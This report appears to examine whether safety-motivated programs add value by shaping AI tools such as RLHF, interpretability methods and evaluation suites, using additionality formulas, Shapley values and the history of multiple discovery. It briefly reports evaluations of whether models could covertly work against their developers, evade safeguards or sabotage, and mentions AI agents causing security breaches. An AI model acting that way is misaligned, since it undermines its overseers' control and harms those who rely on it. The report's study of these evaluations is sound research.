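# Whether safety motives add value by shaping AI tools that would be built anyway

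## What it means to shape a tool rather than create it

AI alignment is the research field concerned with making AI systems act as their developers intend. Besides findings, it produces tools, such as methods for looking inside a neural network, tests for dangerous behavior, and languages for stating exactly what a piece of software must do. Many people with no interest in alignment also want such tools and would probably have built something similar eventually. That makes it hard to say what an alignment program achieved by building one. It may have achieved very little, or its concern for safety may have shaped the tool in valuable ways.

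Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments, is a much-debated case. People rate or compare the system's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, which he had meant as a first step toward harder alignment problems. He argued in part that the work had not done much to hasten dangerous AI, since it was increasingly certain that people would have done RLHF anyway.

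A commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference, and if they would not have, he did harm by giving the AI industry a useful technique. Christiano replied that doing things "sooner and in a different way matters". He added that by the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would have made no difference to the arrival of general AI either, because somebody else would have done it.

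The reply is logically sound, because a tool that would have been built anyway might have been built at a different time or in a different form. But the reply doesn't show how large that difference is, and it could be tiny.

### Existence, timing and shape

Arguments of this kind compare the world with one that nobody can observe, so it helps to name the thing on the other side of the comparison. The default path is what other people would have built, when and in what form, had the safety-motivated program not existed. Additionality is the difference between what happened and the default path. A program can claim additionality for a tool on three grounds:

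- The tool exists because of the program. On the default path nobody builds it.
- The tool arrived earlier. Others would have built much the same thing, some months or years later. The value of the head start is the timing effect.
- The tool arrived in a different form. Others would have built a tool for the same job, but with different properties. The value of the difference is the shaping effect.

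Christiano wrote in the comments that RLHF was definitely going to happen sooner or later, so he did not credit his team with its existence. He did claim that they affected when it arrived and what form it took. He said his team worked on the method before it mattered much commercially, and that having it early let researchers start on whatever came next. He also thought it was good to push people toward "something cleaner and more flexible" than the makeshift alternatives.

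Different evidence counts against each claim. A single independent team with the same tool is enough to refute the claim about existence. The claim about timing can still hold if that team finished later. The claim about shape can hold even if a rival tool came out on the same day, provided the rival lacks some property that matters. This claim is also the hardest to check, because a critic has to know what the alternative tool would have been like as well as whether somebody would have made it.

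### Design, openness and safety orientation

Almost any change could count as giving a tool "a different form", so a program that claims to have done this should name the property it changed. Most such properties concern the tool's general design, its terms of access, or the dangers it can detect.

RLHF is an example of shaping a tool's design. Christiano worried that developers would settle for a method that gave them no way to change the reward function, the rule that scores the system's behavior. RLHF keeps that rule in a separate component, so a developer who decides that the ratings reward the wrong thing can collect new ratings, or bring in better judges, and train again. Christiano thought this mattered beyond RLHF, since several more ambitious alignment proposals also depend on learning a reward from an overseer whose time is scarce. One of them is debate, in which AI systems argue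 against each other in front of a human judge. Filters and hand-written prompts might have made a chatbot about as polite, but they would have given those proposals much less to build on.

Openness means the terms on which outsiders can use, inspect, change and redistribute a tool. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, is paying for an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce software and hardware designs with mathematical proofs of correctness, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. A company that built the same toolkit might well have kept it private or charged for it. But an open license counts as shaping only if the tool would otherwise have been less open, and several leading proof tools were open source long before ARIA existed.

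Safety orientation covers the design choices that make a tool better at finding, measuring or preventing dangerous behavior in AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an example from November 2026. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, will examine selected OpenAI models, some of them unreleased, along with training data and records of behavior that OpenAI has flagged, to learn whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. People designing a test to help customers choose between two chatbots would have little reason to investigate either question.

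### Why moonshots raise the question

An alignment moonshot is an ambitious program that is unlikely to succeed in full but would be very valuable if it did. Its backers have to say what the money buys if the main goal fails. A natural answer is spillovers, which are benefits outside a research program's intended goal. The argument is that even if nobody ends up with provably safe AI, the attempt produces better software tools, which are a partial return on the investment.

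Funding can depend on whether a program would create a tool or only shape it, as with ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program. In the program's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) writes that any ARIA program should aim at a capability that could bring massive social and economic returns and that is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The last condition is a demanding test of additionality, because it comes close to requiring that the capability would not exist without ARIA. The program had a decent case for passing this test because, according to an earlier edition of *Safeguarded AI*, very little research effort had gone into approaches that offer quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems.

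ARIA had planned to fund specialized AI systems that would use its mathematical tools, and to demonstrate them in settings such as energy grids, with guarantees that a general-purpose chatbot cannot offer. It abandoned much of this plan because frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected, which undercut its assumption that developers might keep the riskiest models from general release. ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged, but since it revised its thesis in May 2026, the toolkit has gone from an input to the plan to its main focus. ARIA is now broadening the toolkit and applying it to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

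A goal's additionality does not automatically extend to its by-products. Hardly anyone was working on quantitative guarantees for advanced AI, but many people want software without security holes, and some of them have a great deal of money. A backer who shows that the goal was neglected therefore hasn't yet shown that the by-products needed their support. If anything, the more widely useful a by-product is, the less likely it is to have needed that support, because more people had their own reasons to build it.

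*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns funders that public money spent mainly on making AI systems more useful may simply replace work that companies would have done. Alignment work both reduces risk and increases usefulness, and companies already have strong incentives to pursue usefulness. The paper advises funders to favor projects with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. This amounts to advice about how to shape a tool, since two versions of the same tool can differ a good deal in that ratio.

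### Three kinds of tool, and who else pays for them

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, instead of only observing its outputs. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. One common technique, the probing classifier, is a small model trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. Another technique, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize. In the branch called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the network's internal computations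 step by step.

Much of interpretability research began without any safety motive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it through computer vision and language research, from studies of small networks in the 1980s to a 2014 project that visualized what the layers of an image classifier responded to. Commercial investment has followed. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, as partners. It also reports two results that people could want without worrying about rogue AI: it halved a language model's rate of made-up answers and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

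Safety money is still hard to separate from other money. Goodfire describes alignment as its mission. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* dates Goodfire's talks with OpenAI to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A company that wants to prevent such breaches by its own product has both a safety motive and a commercial one, and it would probably have had both on the default path.

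An evaluation suite is a set of tasks and scoring rules that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. It might contain programming problems with hidden checks on the answers, or situations in which a model could conceal a mistake. Model safety evaluations, as Guest and colleagues use the term, look for dangerous capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, or both. Evaluation in general would continue without a safety program, because developers want scores to guide training and advertise their models, customers want them to compare models, and universities build benchmarks as ordinary research.

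Tests for dangerous behavior have a narrower set of buyers, and politics accounts for some of the demand. ITPro describes agreements in which OpenAI gave four evaluators (Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce) deep access. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The agreements followed several incidents with OpenAI's agents, and the company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. If safety advocates helped create that political pressure, some of the demand would not exist without them.

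Formal specification languages let an engineer state what a system must do in notation with an exact mathematical meaning. For example, the requirement that a program sort a list of numbers would become two conditions: no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. A verification tool then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Chip designers, aerospace and railway firms, cloud companies and defense agencies all pay for such tools because a fault discovered after release can be ruinous or fatal. AI may add to the demand. ARIA argues that its toolkit is needed because AI agents now write software far faster than people can check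 it.

### How much freedom a builder has

Behind most disagreements about shape lie two opposing presumptions.

On one view, commercial demand determines most of a tool's form. Developers work with the same networks and mathematics, and their customers want roughly the same things, so the result looks similar whoever builds it first. The history of interpretability gives this view some support. Sparse autoencoders rest on decades of earlier work in signal processing and neuroscience, as Barez and colleagues point out, and recent efforts to map the circuits inside language models resemble attempts in the 1990s to extract simple machines from much smaller networks. Christiano leans this way. He told his critic that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while the critic sees more contingency and chance. That fits somewhat awkwardly with his claim to have pushed RLHF toward a better design,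 unless he thinks that the improvement was modest or that others would eventually have adopted it.

The opposing view is that early builders have latitude because they have no customers to please yet. Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Whoever built it then could build it more or less as they liked. Later users often adapt what exists because starting again takes more work.

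Interpretability also gives this view some support, though the safety motive's effect there was sometimes negative. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a second research community that formed alongside the established one in natural language processing, with many newcomers drawn by the argument that language models threatened human survival. Until mid-2023, its members shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication altogether, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. The safety motive therefore affected openness, sometimes by making the work harder for outsiders to find.

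It is less clear whether the newcomers also built a different kind of tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes the mechanistic branch by its safety motivation and its ambition to reverse-engineer a network completely, perhaps into something as explicit as program code. Few customers, if any, seem to have been asking for that at the time. But according to *Mechanistic?*, attempts to separate mechanistic work from other interpretability research soon became untenable. If so, the newcomers may have changed the field's culture more than its tools.

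Neither presumption has to hold for a whole tool. Demand strongly influences the properties that buyers notice, such as accuracy, speed and cost, so claims that a safety program deserves credit for those warrant skepticism. Demand has much less influence on whether the license lets competitors use the tool for free, or whether the tool is tested for harms to third parties. Builders probably have the most freedom to shape these features, at least until someone with money takes an interest in them.

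## Separating the value of a tool from the value of changing it

A safety program that releases a popular tool can claim credit only for the difference from what would have happened without the program, not for all the good the tool does. The formula below separates these two amounts. It is an informal formula made for this report rather than an established method, and its main use is to let people argue about one term at a time.

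V = (T0 − T1) · a1 · u + a0 · Δu / λ − H

V is the value the program added, net of harm. The timing effect is (T0 − T1) · a1 · u, and the shaping effect is a0 · Δu / λ. H is the harm from capability side-effects, which occur when a safety-motivated tool helps make AI systems more powerful.

T0 is the date the tool would have arrived on the default path, which has to be estimated from evidence about what other people were building. T1 is the date it actually arrived, so T0 − T1 is the head start in years. Let u be the tool's yearly value once everyone who will eventually use it does so, and a1 the share of those people who get it sooner because of the early release. This is usually only some of them, since others wouldn't have heard of the tool or needed it until later. The value of the extra use is the head start multiplied by a1 and u. If nobody else would ever have built the tool, the head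 start lasts as long as the tool stays useful, so a claim to have brought a tool into existence is a claim to a very long head start.

The value of shaping takes one more step to calculate because the benefit fades. Δu is the extra value per year that the shaped form would give if every user had it instead of the default form. When the default version would have appeared, a share a0 of users have the shaped form. That share then shrinks at a speed that depends partly on how easily people can strip the property out or do without it. If it shrinks at a constant rate λ, it is a0 · e^(−λt) after t years, and the extra benefit is then a0 · Δu · e^(−λt) per year. Adding this up over all future years gives a0 · Δu / λ, which is a0 · Δu multiplied by the average time a user keeps the property, 1/λ years.

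### An invented example

These numbers are hypothetical. They could be in millions of pounds or points on a scale of risk reduction, as long as every term uses the same unit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| T0 − T1 | Head start over the default path | 0.5 years |
| a1 | Share of users who get the tool early | 0.3 |
| u | Yearly value of the tool at full adoption | 10 |
| Δu | Extra yearly value of the shaped form at full adoption | 2 |
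| a0 | Share of users who have the shaped form at first | 0.4 |
| λ | Rate at which that share decays | 0.25 a year |

The timing effect is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. The shaping effect is 0.4 × 2 / 0.25 = 3.2. Together they come to 4.7 before subtracting any harm. A program that claimed the tool's whole value over ten years would report 10 × 10 = 100, more than twenty times the program's actual effect.

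Only 40 percent of users got the improvement, and they kept it for four years on average, so the shaping effect may look small for a program that made the tool a fifth better. If λ is 1 instead of 0.25, they keep it for one year on average and shaping is worth only 0.8. The total drops to 2.3, and most of it now comes from timing.

The result is just as sensitive to a1. Suppose the early release moves the whole course of adoption forward, so that every eventual user gets the tool half a year sooner. Then a1 is 1 and timing is worth 5, more than shaping even at the slower rate of decay. So nobody can say in general that shape matters more than speed. (The formula also omits a small bonus: early users have the better form during the head start, which is worth another 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3.)

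### How much harm cancels the benefit

With the original numbers, the total turns negative once H exceeds 4.7. If λ is 1, it takes only 2.3.

These thresholds are of little use without an estimate of the harm done by hastening dangerous AI. Suppose, to invent another number, that bringing it forward by a month does 10 units of harm. A tool that brings it forward by about two weeks would then cancel everything the program achieved. People who think hastening does a lot of harm should therefore care more about H than about any other term, including those that program reports usually emphasize.

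Christiano's critic argued that work on RLHF was either redundant or harmful. This is a serious objection to the timing effect, because when a technique makes AI more useful, the head start that produces the benefit also produces the harm. The objection is weaker against shaping. A program that released a better version on the day the ordinary one was due would still add the 3.2, and it wouldn't speed up AI development unless the better design also made AI more capable.

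The size of H depends on the tool. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives automated negotiation as an example of a tool at the edge of AI progress. It might speed up the arrival of powerful AI by attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is probably very small. By contrast, a tool that automates research in one field could help automate research in others. For such a tool, Forethought would compare the benefit of having it earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

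Even the sign of H is open to dispute. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI by a year might well reduce the total risk to humanity, since AI is probably the most dangerous of the coming technologies. But it also argues that alignment research has diminishing returns, so after a long enough delay, another year would add more risk from other inventions, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, than it would remove from AI.

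*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a formal model to give a different reason why going slower can backfire. The model includes a rule that slows AI development to keep risk under a ceiling. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's fitted value, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with developing at full speed. Weaker research requires a bigger slowdown, and a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total risk if it lasts for more months.

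If delay is harmful, hastening AI is a benefit and H is negative. That may be true, but readers should be wary of a safety program whose total value is positive only if H is negative.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

Philosophers have a more general version of this bookkeeping. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, ask how much of the value of some feature of the world is due to a particular event. The feature can be anything good or bad, such as a headache or the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards. They split the answer into three factors:

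- Significance is the change in the feature's total value divided by the change in how long it lasts.
- Persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event.
- Contingency is the change in how long it lasts as a fraction of its persistence.

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance cancels the durations and leaves the change in value. In the paper's example, a feature could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event added. Their product is 9, which equals the total value the event added.

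The timing effect fits this framework. A tool with a ten-year life and a half-year head start has a persistence of 10 and a contingency of 0.05. Its significance is 3, because the extra half year adds 1.5 units of value. Multiplying the three values again gives 1.5.

Shaping a tool fits MacAskill and colleagues' definitions badly if the feature is the tool itself. A better version may last exactly as long as the ordinary version would have, so the tool's contingency is zero and calculating its significance means dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions make the most intuitive sense when an event mainly makes a feature last longer.

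One remedy is to treat the shaped property, rather than the whole tool, as the feature being valued. An open license that nobody would otherwise have offered has a contingency of 1. With the numbers above, its average persistence is 4 years and its significance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 a year, so its value is 0.8 × 4 × 1 = 3.2. This version suits a program that can identify exactly what it changed.

The other remedy is to use the paper's alternative definitions. Significance becomes the feature's average value per year given the event, and contingency becomes the fraction of its total value that depends on the event. The tool then keeps its full significance of a little over 10 a year, but only about 3 percent of its value depends on the shaping. That low figure is a useful corrective for a program inclined to emphasize its tool's importance. But contingency becomes harder to estimate, as the paper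 concedes, because it now has to cover every way the event changed the feature's value.

The paper also warns that the expected value of a product isn't generally the product of the expected values, which applies directly to λ. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. The shaping effect is then equally likely to be 3.2 or 0.8, for an average of 2. Averaging the two rates first, to get 0.625, would give an effect of 1.28 instead. Much of the expected value of shaping comes from the chance that the property lasts a long time, so using a single best guess about decay will tend to undervalue shaping.

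### Which technology comes first

The formula gives every month of head start the same value, but some months may matter far more than others, depending on what else people are inventing at the time.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose in *Differential technology development* that governments and other funders try to influence the relative timing of inventions by delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and bringing forward defenses, safety technologies and safer substitutes. They model this on the promotion of low-emission technologies to curb climate change. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They offer it as one way to come up with policies, which would then need a broader assessment. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the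 idea under a new name.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wanted defenses against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. Nielsen worries that people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. A country with a missile shield, for example, may be readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, even though the shield sounds defensive. Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence, and Nielsen suspects that few people today would include superintelligence.

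This ambiguity makes it harder to rank whole technologies, but it creates more opportunities to add value by shaping them, because the same kind of tool can be protective in one form and dangerous in another. A test of how well an AI system can hack might show defenders what to prepare for, but it might also give developers a score to train toward. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that such metrics tend to speed up progress on whatever they measure. Changing who can see the test questions might do more good than releasing the same test a year earlier.

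Forethought nevertheless makes a strong case for speed. It doubts that anyone could bring an important AI application forward by decades, because the market will eventually supply what people value. The possible gain may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and could be many months or even years for those that have weaker incentives or are harder to envision. But when AI is advancing quickly, even a small gain could put a capability that reduces a risk ahead of the capability that creates it, which could have a large effect on how things turn out.

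### When order matters more than time gained

Whether the order matters depends on how the damage happens, since some dangers do harm month after month and others do most of it at once.

Suppose attackers get AI systems that find security holes in software in January, and defenders would get a verification tool that can prove the holes aren't there in July. Bringing the tool forward to April prevents three months of break-ins, and bringing it forward again to January prevents another three. If break-ins happen at a steady rate, the second improvement is worth no more than the first, even though only the second gives defenders the tool as soon as the attackers' systems arrive. Bringing the tool forward to the previous October prevents no further break-ins by these systems, because they don't exist yet. The benefit in this case depends on the total time gained, not counting any time before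 the attackers' systems arrive.

This is also why protective work can be worthwhile after a danger has appeared. As first released, *Differential technology development* (2022) said that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is plausible for carbon emissions, where each year of cleaner energy prevents some damage, but much less plausible for the self-replicating machines that worried Bostrom, since a single release could be fatal.

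With a danger of that second type, whether the protective tool arrives before the danger matters far more than how much time is gained. Suppose a catastrophe will cause a loss of L units unless the tool is in use on the day the danger arrives. If the tool would have been six months late, speeding it up by five months prevents none of the loss, while speeding it up by seven months prevents all of it.

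In practice nobody knows when the danger will arrive, which makes the contrast less sharp. Let p be the probability per year that it arrives, and assume p is roughly constant over the period. The chance that the danger arrives during the head start is about p · (T0 − T1), so the expected benefit is L · p · (T0 − T1), which is proportional to the time gained, just like the ordinary timing effect. So before the event, the possibility of changing the order is mostly a reason to value each month gained more highly.

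A year of head start is worth a1 · u through ordinary use and L · p through the chance of getting the order right. In the example, a1 · u is 3, so if p is 10 percent, order matters more whenever L exceeds 30, or three years of the tool's full value. If L is 200, the half-year head start would be worth 10 units for its effect on the order alone, about twice the 4.7 from everything else. A three-week head start would be worth about 1.2. Forethought's argument can therefore justify small speed-ups, but only if the loss is large, the danger is fairly likely to arrive around that time, and the tool would prevent it.

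A protective tool has to be in use, and by the right people, when the danger arrives. A tool that reaches 30 percent of users may be nearly useless against an attacker who can target any of the other 70 percent. The program also must not bring the danger forward. If it brings the tool forward by six months and the danger by four, the tool gains only two months on the danger.

Some dangers fall between the two types. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models how fast society should scale up a risky technology when measures such as safety research or vaccines can make it safe. In the model, these measures can become less effective as use of the technology grows. If they do, a month of protective work achieves more if done early, even if it doesn't change which technology comes first.

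The ordering argument can support shaping too. The default tool might arrive in time but lack the protective property, as when a test suite measures usefulness but doesn't test for covert sabotage. The relevant date is then when somebody else would have added tests for sabotage. But the shaped property has to survive until the danger arrives. If the danger arrives three years after the default tool would have appeared, the share of users who still have the property will have fallen from 40 percent to 19 percent with λ at 0.25, and to 2 percent with λ at 1. An improvement that fades that quickly would protect few users unless the danger came very soon.

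### Several funders, one effect

Most tools have more than one contributor. Suppose a foundation pays the engineers, an AI company lets them test the tool on its models, and a university maintains the code. If the shaped version would have failed without all three, each can truthfully say that the whole shaping effect of 3.2 would have been lost without its help. Adding their claims together gives 9.6, which counts the same effect three times.

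*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the mistake is adding the organizations' individual impacts together. Each organization compares the real world with a different hypothetical one, in which it alone stayed out and the others reacted accordingly. Their combined impact is the difference between the real world and one in which they all stayed out, which is 3.2.

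The error can waste money as well as inflate reported benefits. If three organizations each spend 2 units and credit themselves with the same benefit of 3.2, each thinks it has made a good investment, even though together they have spent 6 to get 3.2.

Asking what would have happened without each contributor can also leave no one with credit. *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so by this usual comparison neither made any difference. Similarly, if two funders would each have paid for an open license alone, neither funder made a difference to whether it was paid for.

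The essay's preferred solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result into shares that always add up to the total. The rule supposes that the parties join a project one at a time, credits each with whatever its arrival adds, and averages that credit over every possible order of arrival. When the foundation, the company and the university are all necessary, whoever arrives last adds the whole 3.2. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets about 1.07. When either of two funders would have been enough, whoever arrives first adds the whole 3.2, so each gets 1.6.

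Shapley values are better for dividing credit than for making decisions. A participant in the forum discussion imagined an action that costs $2 and tips a project into success, producing $1 billion of benefit. If so many others have contributed that the person's share of the credit is one billionth, the action appears to be worth only $1, so the person declines it and the $1 billion is lost. The usual comparison gets this case right because the others have already done their part. By the same reasoning, if the foundation and the company have already spent their money, the university should weigh the full 3.2 against its own 2. If all three are still deciding, they should decide together, weighing 3.2 against 6.

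The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. In one of the essay's examples, a government builds a vaccination system and a charity sends reminders that bring in another 500,000 people. If they count as two parties, they split the credit for those vaccinations equally, 250,000 each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. A foundation could increase its share of the effect of shaping a tool by treating the company and the university as a single partner.

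Even the separate claims may not be comparable. Organizations that raise money for charity often estimate how much their donors would have given anyway. According to *Rethink Priorities webinar measuring counterfactual impact*, when organizations use similar surveys, around 60 percent of the apparent difference between their estimates comes from their methods rather than from real differences in their donors' motives. Two funders of the same open tool could disagree as widely about its shaping effect only because one assumed that a competitor would have released its code and the other assumed that it wouldn't.

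## Estimating what would have been built anyway

Evidence about what would have been built anyway comes from independent inventions, competing products, users' accounts and old forecasts. All of it is biased in one direction or another, and most of it is more useful for estimating when a tool would have been built than what it would have been like.

### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone in 1876, for example, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, although nobody can know in advance what they will be.

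Ogburn believed this because most inventions recombine older ones. The inventors of the telegraph already had batteries, coils and circuits, and needed to add little more than a sounding device and a code. *William Fielding Ogburn* describes his view that demand steers inventors' efforts but has more effect on what people do with an invention once they have it.

The sociologist Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. For alignment work, the knowledge and tools usually existed already, but there is often a good case that nobody was paying attention. By Christiano's account, this was true of RLHF before 2017, so an estimate of when it would have been built anyway should start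 from when other people would have begun to care about it and add the time they would have needed to build it.

Merton noticed that his hypothesis about independent discoveries had itself been discovered independently many times. Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and many others had remarked on such discoveries over a century and a half, but hardly anyone had studied them systematically. So the fact that several people had the idea for a tool doesn't show that someone would soon have built it.

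We come closest to observing what would have been built anyway when an inventor keeps a discovery secret. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and that others later made them without his help. A company that keeps a tool to itself for two years creates the same kind of test, because everyone else continues working without it. Programs that publish promptly lose this evidence, but that is a poor reason not to publish.

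The gap between independent inventors also gives a rough estimate of the head start. For Bell and Gray, the gap was close to zero. Gregor Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865, 35 years before three botanists reached similar results in 1900. But almost nobody used his work in the meantime, so although T0 − T1 in the formula was large, a1 was nearly zero.

Some biases make a program look more necessary than it was. People usually stop building a tool when they learn that it already exists, so the record understates how many would have invented it independently. Inventors also dislike finding out that they had rivals, which Merton thought helped explain why scientists had neglected the study of independent discoveries. A program's own staff therefore probably shouldn't be the only people looking for its competitors.

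Other biases make the program look redundant. Ogburn stressed that borrowing is much easier than inventing, so a tool that seems independent may be a copy. His list with Thomas also leaves out everything that only one person invented, so it can't show what fraction of inventions would have happened anyway. Merton answered, in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the exceptions needing explanation. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because any discovery made only once can be explained as a multiple that somebody cut short.

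### The same invention in a different form

Whether two people have invented the same thing depends on how broadly one describes it. Ogburn and Thomas said their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They credited both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, even though Laplace's account was more detailed. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's and Harvey's contributions differed so much.

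Photography appears on the list as a single invention, made by Daguerre and Niépce and also by Talbot, both in 1839. But Daguerre's process produced one picture on a metal plate, while Talbot's produced a paper negative from which he could print copies. Someone who had funded Talbot could claim a good deal of credit for the ability to make copies, but almost none for the existence of photography.

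Even strong believers in inevitability leave room for people to shape the details of a technology. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly claims that if history ran again, the same "abstracted inventions" would appear in roughly the same order. The word "abstracted" limits this claim to the general idea of an invention and leaves its details open. His evidence includes trends that hold steady when people try to shift them, and ancient societies on different continents that developed technologies in similar sequences with little or no contact. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) also quotes Ogburn and Thomas on the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have invented. They asked whether it wasn't inevitable, given railroads and electric motors. It probably was, but its voltage, fares and brake quality could still have been different.

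Separate teams have also arrived at similar interpretability methods, but this doesn't show whether a company working alone would have released the code.

The remedy is to estimate the default path one property at a time. If a program claims it made a tool open, the relevant evidence is how many independent versions were open, though a handful of versions is weak evidence. For example, if three rivals each had a 40 percent chance of choosing an open license, all three would still have stayed closed 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Finding three closed rivals therefore supports the program's claim but falls far short of proving it.

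### Rivals, users and forecasts

A rival tool built without safety money is the most direct evidence of the form a tool would have taken anyway, since anyone can inspect it. But the rival's designers may have read the program's papers or hired its staff, in which case any resemblance reflects the program's influence rather than its redundancy. A good free tool can also discourage others from building competitors, and an evaluator may then mistake the lack of competitors for a lack of demand. Rivals designed before the program published anything are therefore much stronger evidence than later ones.

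Users can say what they would have done without the tool, including nothing, but their answers depend on memory and self-interest. A company that wants to look farsighted may say it was about to build the same thing, while a researcher who relies on a free tool has reason to call it irreplaceable. Their past choices are better evidence. When an organization changes tools, as Apollo Research did with its evaluation framework, the tool it gave up shows what it had been willing to use.

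Forecasts recorded before the work began avoid hindsight bias, but funding applicants have an incentive to predict that nobody else will do the work. Builders also misjudge their own schedules. Christiano meant to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious method by the end of that year. He later judged both timelines about 2.5 times too optimistic. Institutions make similar errors, as ARIA's cancelled funding track shows. Someone who misjudges their own timeline by a factor of 2.5 is unlikely to predict to within six months when a competitor would have finished.

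A useful forecast would specify both the tool and its properties. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely it is that any company without safety funding will release an open-source test for covert sabotage by the end of 2028. But if the program goes ahead, nobody will learn what would have happened without it. The best substitute is to forecast what happens where the program hasn't reached, such as in a neighboring field or at a company that doesn't follow its work.

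### The dispute over RLHF

The longest exchange under Christiano's 2023 post, with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, draws on nearly all of this evidence. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released earlier, and so deserved most of the credit or blame for ChatGPT's success. He also thought that nobody else had been close to building it. In the year and a half between the two releases, he wrote, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. (OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, so the gap was nearer two and a half years, which helps his case.)

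He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind would have raised the same problem, since Geoffrey Irving had moved there after leading OpenAI's first team fine-tuning language models this way. The standard is sensible, but it leaves very few labs that could count as independent.

Christiano replied that others would have built RLHF once it mattered commercially. If so, the lack of rivals in 2021 is weak evidence about what companies would have built in 2023. He also cited John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 in any case, and then done RLHF "or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully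 that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

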